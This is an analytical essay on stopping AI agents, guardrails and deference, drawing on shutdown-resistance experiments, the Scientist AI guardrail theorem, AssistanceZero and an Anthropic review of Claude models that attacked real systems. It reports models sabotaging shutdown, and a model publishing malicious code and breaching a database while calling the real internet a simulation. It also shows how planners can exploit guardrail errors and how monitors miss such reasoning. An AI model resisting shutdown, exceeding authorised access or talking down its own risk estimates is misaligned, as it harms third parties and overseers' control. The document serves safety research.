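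In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) compares AI agents with older machines that people have had to learn to stop. Pressing the red button on an escalator is generally safe, although a needless stop can injure riders. In a chemical plant, an abrupt shutdown can cause the leak it was meant to prevent, so trained operators have to shut equipment down in a set order. On a railway, halting one train affects others across the network. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez finds that the law rarely specifies what this means in practice.

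Failing to stop is still a serious problem. Perez used two language models to classify reports of harm involving AI and found that nothing stopped the system in about 80 per cent of 1,213 incidents. This figure doesn't show how often stopping works, because a database of harmful incidents will contain few cases in which somebody stopped a system in time.

A guardrail with a fixed harm threshold can make a dangerous stop more likely. Suppose finishing the operation carries a 5 per cent risk of serious harm and stopping halfway carries a 40 per cent risk. A guardrail that refuses any action with a risk above 1 per cent will block the robot from finishing, because it checks the risk of the proposed action but not the risk of blocking it.

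Bengio and colleagues' 2026 guardrail partly fixes this because it compares acting with abstaining. Finishing the operation lowers the risk from 40 to 5 per cent, so the guardrail allows it. But it doesn't compare the proposed action with other ways of acting. If the robot proposed a reckless way to finish, with a 50 per cent risk, the log-odds of harm would rise by about 0.41. That is below a threshold of 0.5, so the guardrail would allow it even if a much safer way to finish was available.

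Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their framework assumes withholding is the cautious option. They say that the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining is itself risky, and that a system that takes actions needs a cautious default. For a surgical robot, this might mean controlling the bleeding and handing over to a surgeon. For an aircraft, it might mean holding a steady course until a pilot takes control. Someone has to work out a fallback for each stage of the task and check that the machine can still carry it out when the guardrail intervenes. Refusing is easier before the operation begins, so a guardrail should assess the whole plan first, as well as each step.

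*Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that stopping software and restoring an earlier copy can go wrong even when the copy is perfect. For example, an agent moving a company's accounts to a new system might pay a supplier, and somebody might then halt it and restore a copy from before the payment. The agent's records would show the bill as unpaid, so it might pay again. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) says that reversing cleanly after such outside effects is the hardest part of building its system, and argues that a choice between allowing and denying is too crude for agents.

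*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends a range of responses, from slowing or pausing an agent to isolating it or shutting it down completely. It makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for undoing the agent's effects where necessary. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) adds that operators need a safe way to restart an agent that was interrupted by mistake. Operators would often need to do this, given the false-alarm rates of current guardrails.

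## Whether trained systems keep either protection

Both designs assume exact Bayesian reasoning, which neural networks only approximate. A network's behaviour may also not follow from its probabilities. A trained system therefore keeps either protection only if its estimates are good enough and it uses them as the theory requires.

### An assistant that doesn't know what it is building

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only when the human had fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In their version of the video game Minecraft, a person builds a house from blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both players gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each mistake.

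They first tried PPO, a standard trial-and-error learning method, and the assistant built almost nothing. It didn't know the plan and got most blocks wrong at first, so it mainly learned that placing blocks loses points.

AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. One part of its network predicts which block belongs in each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, then uses both predictions to plan.

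To train, the assistant also needs a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared eight models of their behaviour. The model that predicted people's moves worst was a version of the noisily rational human that much of the theory of deference assumes. The researchers chose a model that combines planning with imitation of the recorded players, and used it to compare AssistanceZero with two methods that resemble the early stages of training a chatbot.

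| Assistant | Actions the simulated human took | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human builders | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real players, AssistanceZero scored 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

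This is how an assistance game should work, but the experiment did not test whether the assistant would accept shutdown, because the game has no off switch. Players can only move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The assistant can carry on building after a correction, but not after a shutdown.

The work also shows how training can weaken the theory's assumptions. The part of the network that predicts the goal tended to fit the houses it had seen most recently, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to add a penalty for drifting from its earlier predictions. While trying to improve PPO, they rewarded the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself. Rewarding the assistant this way removes the shared payoff that gives it a reason to defer.

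*The Oversight Game* comes closer to testing deference in language models. It trained one model as an agent and another as its overseer, on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The agent learned to ask for help at risky steps, and safety violations fell. However, the training reward penalised violations directly, so the result shows that language models can learn to defer but doesn't show that uncertainty about people's wishes makes them do so.

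### Language models that avoid shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues cited experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which language models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the researchers gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, they told the model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

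OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when the researchers made clear that it should shut down even in the middle of its task. The rate fell to 2 per cent when they told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

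A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them that the way to shut down was to keep running the command. Telling the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them also eliminated it.

Thorstad considers this weak evidence that future systems would resist shutdown when doing so would cause a catastrophe. The models were doing one harmless task, most of the resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions solved the problem. This is a fair reading of a single experiment, but someone who needs to stop a machine in a hurry may not word the order carefully, so how models respond to ambiguous orders still matters.

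The results don't test the theory of deference, because nobody built these models as assistance-game agents. Their training wasn't designed to give them a prior over the user's preferences or to reward them for satisfying those preferences. A machine with such a prior might be unsure whether the user wants it to finish the problems or stop, and it should treat a shutdown notice as evidence that the user wants it to stop. The experiments show why designers would want a machine with an incentive to defer, but not whether training can produce one.

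### A planner finds the guardrail's mistakes

A guardrail that is nearly always right can still fail when an agent chooses among many plans. Suppose the agent has 9,000 safe plans and 1,000 dangerous ones, and the guardrail approves all the safe plans and, by mistake, one dangerous plan. If the agent picked at random from the approved plans, it would choose the dangerous one about once in 9,000 tries.

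The dangerous plans may also be the most rewarding, as in the bandit experiment, where high rewards could cause an explosion. An agent that picks the most rewarding approved plan will then choose a dangerous one whenever the guardrail approves any. If the guardrail's errors are independent, the chance of this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. If a more capable agent can generate 5,000 dangerous plans, the chance rises to over 99 per cent, although the guardrail is as accurate as before. The agent doesn't need to intend to deceive the guardrail, or even know that it exists.

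The exact pessimistic harm bound would rule this out, but an approximation of it might not. Bengio and colleagues show in their 2026 paper that, with enough computing power, the probability of meeting a question on which the predictor is wrongly confident falls towards zero. That is reassuring if questions arrive at random, but less so if a planner is searching for such questions. The paper's safety argument does not cover deliberately adversarial questions.

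Bengio and colleagues recommend a tighter threshold for uncertain estimates. This leaves a margin for error, but a planner could still exploit any case where the error is larger than the margin.

A deferring machine has a similar problem with its own estimates. Suppose it compares ten actions that are all worth 0, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 15. An ideal Bayesian machine corrects for this, but a trained network may not, and an inflated estimate gives it less reason to ask a human. If it does ask, a competent person can still catch the mistake.

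### The chance that training produces a dangerous predictor

A predictor could also be dangerous without an agent searching for its mistakes, if its own errors formed a pattern that led to harm. The main theorem in the 2026 paper limits the chance that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. The theorem is:

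P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The two factors are defined by grouping all possible predictors into bands by their loss, which measures how far a predictor is from the true posterior. Training starts with a random network and adjusts it to lower the loss.

- **R_shell** is the fraction of predictors that are dangerous in the worst band, before any training.
- **C_bad** is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous fraction within any band.

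Suppose that in each band, at most one predictor in a million is dangerous before training, and that training makes dangerous predictors at most 50 times more common within the band. Then at most one predictor in 20,000 is dangerous in each band after training, and the same limit holds overall, however training moves predictors between bands. This is the whole proof, so the theorem is only as informative as the two assumed limits.

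Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Their example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical replies to each. If one predictor in 100 would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction of predictors making all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

They offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But expecting R_shell to be tiny depends on errors not sharing a cause. A predictor that underestimated the danger of flattery could make the same mistake with every user, and the fraction of dangerous predictors might then be closer to one in 100 than to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The argument also doesn't cover harms that need only one mistake, such as deleting the company's only copy of its records.

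### No rewards for consequences

To keep C_bad small, Bengio and colleagues forbid training signals based on the consequences of the predictor's answers. In one of their examples, a number goes up or down by one at each step. If the predictor publishes a forecast between 25 and 75 per cent for the chance of an increase, that forecast becomes the actual chance. Forecasts of 30 and 70 per cent are therefore equally accurate, and the predictor could steer the number by choosing between them. It might learn to do so if training rewarded it for where the number ended up.

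The ban stops developers from rewarding, ranking or selecting predictors according to what their answers cause. A company that tried several versions and kept the one with the best results after release would break it. Developers may add later observations to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence for the predictor to explain.

The formal version of the ban requires training to treat certain futures symmetrically if neither the past nor the prior distinguishes them. In the example, a predictor with this symmetry cannot steer the number towards 5 from both sides, because it would have to treat −5 the same way. It could still steer towards 0, because swapping left and right does not move 0. Bengio and colleagues admit that the formal requirement is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

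The design also tries to stop the predictor from picking up goals by imitating people. LawZero describes this as teaching the predictor to distinguish "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true". For example, the training data would record that the Flat Earth Society made a claim about gravity, and the predictor would have to work out whether the claim was true. The 2026 paper sets requirements for converting the data this way but doesn't provide a finished method.

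Without a reward for causing harm, training does not directly favour dangerous predictors, though it could still favour them by accident. Bengio and colleagues say that neither C_bad nor R_shell can be calculated directly in practice. Researchers could look for dangerous predictors within a narrow band, and finding many would show that R_shell is not small. Finding none in a random sample of 1,000 would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only fractions above about 0.3 per cent.

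The theorem does not cover scattered errors caused by too little data or computing power, deliberate misuse by people, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. The first and last exclusions matter most for a guardrail. The argument relies on harmful errors being unlikely to combine by chance, but a capable agent searching for plans that the guardrail will approve can find scattered errors and combine them.

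### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero's research page presents the Scientist AI research plan, a non-technical overview and an experiment on existing language models. In the experiment, models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could often identify which sentence they were processing when researchers disturbed their internal activity. The result may be relevant to whether a model can detect that it is being trained, but the experiment did not test a Scientist AI predictor or guardrail.

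In July, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by NVIDIA to train and evaluate core parts of the system at scale. Until LawZero publishes results from a trained predictor, the main experimental evidence for the design is the bandit simulation. That simulation used exact posteriors, so it does not test how well a neural network would approximate them.

### Models that mistook the real internet for a simulation

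Real incidents have tested how current models handle evidence about their surroundings. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to find secret text on a fictional target's computer. The instructions ruled out internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet.

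In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, and the model used them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model mostly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the evidence as real after only 1 per cent of its actions. After 72 per cent it treated the evidence as part of the simulation, and after the rest it did not address whether the evidence was real. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted parts of the exercise.

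A perfect imitation of the internet would look exactly like the real one, so no observation could favour either theory. But such an imitation would be extremely hard to build, so the theory that the internet was simulated should start with a low prior. The instructions were a reason to raise that prior, though they were only a claim, and a false one. Less perfect simulations should have become less probable as realistic details accumulated.

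A second model, an internal research system, spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion. During the run it judged 31 per cent of its evidence to be real, while separate copies of the model judged 66 per cent of the same evidence to be real.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. In Hadfield-Menell's terms, this was a mistake about what people wanted, whereas Mythos 5 was wrong about an objective fact. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often.

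### What deference would have required

Suppose completing the exercise is worth 10 and attacking a real company is worth −1,000. A machine that cannot ask anyone should then stop if there is more than about a 1 per cent chance that the target is real.

Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run up to an early point in the model's attempt to publish the package and asked it for this probability. Its estimate was 5 per cent, which makes going ahead worth −40.5. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing despite that risk, the model lowered its estimate to between 1 and 2 per cent, or less, without any new evidence. At 1 per cent, going ahead is worth −0.1. Under these utilities, a machine acting on its own estimate should have stopped at 5 per cent, and the lower estimate removed most of the reason to stop.

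Asking a person would have been even better, but the exercise had no step for a person to answer. The testers also believed that the model was cut off from the internet, so if it had only asked for permission, they might have confidently and mistakenly said yes. As in Garber and colleagues' game, the machine had information the humans lacked. It would have needed to show them that information, such as genuine security certificates, so they could check the connection.

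An easy way to stop can also help. The research model had started exploring the internet after its target computer shut down on schedule. Anthropic replayed the episode and gave the model a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model used the command every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the replay began later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it ended the task within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time.

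### What refusal would have required

With the thresholds from the storage example, the average guardrail would have allowed the upload at either of Mythos 5's own estimates, because it refuses only above 5 per cent. The pessimistic guardrail, with its plausibility cutoff at 0.4 per cent, would still have counted the theory that the internet was real. It would have blocked the upload because publishing malicious code is very likely to do harm under that theory.

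The 2026 rule of Bengio and colleagues would probably have blocked the step as well, because even a 1 per cent chance of harm is much higher in log-odds than the almost negligible risk of withholding the package. Both stricter rules would therefore have blocked the step even if the estimated chance of harm had been much too low. They would also have blocked it in a genuine simulation, unless the testers could make the chance of a real target extremely small.

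No rule can help if the system's estimate of the chance of real harm falls to zero. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 why it was continuing after it had acknowledged that real harm was possible. In 56 per cent of cases, it switched to claiming that the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

A guardrail is more useful if it makes its own estimate, as the separate copies did. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. LawZero's distinction between claims and facts could help, because a Scientist AI should treat "this is a simulation" as the agent's claim. No published experiment shows whether a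 trained predictor would do so.

### How well calibrated current models are

A system is calibrated if the things it considers 5 per cent likely happen about one time in 20. A pessimistic guardrail can tolerate some error. If the true chance that a target is real is 80 per cent, a guardrail with a cutoff of 0.4 per cent still counts that possibility when the estimate is 200 times too low. However, the errors in these incidents changed with the context, so they are hard to correct with a fixed margin.

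Soon after Mythos 5 decided to upload the package, 88 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions acknowledged a possible effect on the real world. By the time it published the package, almost none did. The figure later jumped to about 40 per cent after the system replaced the model's working history with a summary. The model also acknowledged possible harm twice as often when Anthropic described the question as a private note. A Bayesian posterior should not depend on who will read the answer. (Anthropic relied on language models to classify many of these answers and advises caution about the exact rates.)

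Better estimates might not have been enough, because the model did not always act on them. In one set of replays, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model noted that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, compared with about 11 per cent without the added evidence, but it went ahead about 45 per cent of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet always stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of replays.

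This gap between belief and action is a bigger problem for deference. In Scientist AI, ordinary code compares the estimate with a threshold to decide whether to block the action, so only the estimate depends on training. A deferring machine must also learn to act on its estimate, unless its designers build in an explicit planner. AssistanceZero has one, a search procedure, but its trained network performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues switched the search off after training. Designers who want faster responses would have a reason to leave it out.

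Instructions also became less effective over time. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to deal only with the systems named in its task, the model stopped immediately in 90 per cent of replays. If three turns passed between the reminder and the action, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The clear instructions that worked in the shutdown experiments may therefore be less reliable in a long task.

Newer models do better, but not well enough to settle whether trained systems keep either protection. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

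Researchers disagree about whether this kind of behaviour will get worse. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio suggests that it comes from imitating people and from rewarding models for results, and that it could become more severe as models improve unless developers train them differently. Anthropic found no single cause. Biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning, which rewards models for results, and it generally declined from one released model to the next. Extra training on alignment reduced it further. These findings count against the idea that training on results always makes biased reasoning worse, but they cover only one company's models and one type of misbehaviour.

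The separate copies of Mythos 5 were much better judges than the model mid-task, but the 79 per cent figure does not show that they were calibrated. A copy that called everything real would have scored even higher, so a test of calibration would also have to include simulated evidence. Very small risks are even harder to check. In the earlier example, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day needed a harm threshold of one in 36 million. Confirming by counting that a guardrail's approved actions were that safe would require observing more than 100 million of them without any harm.
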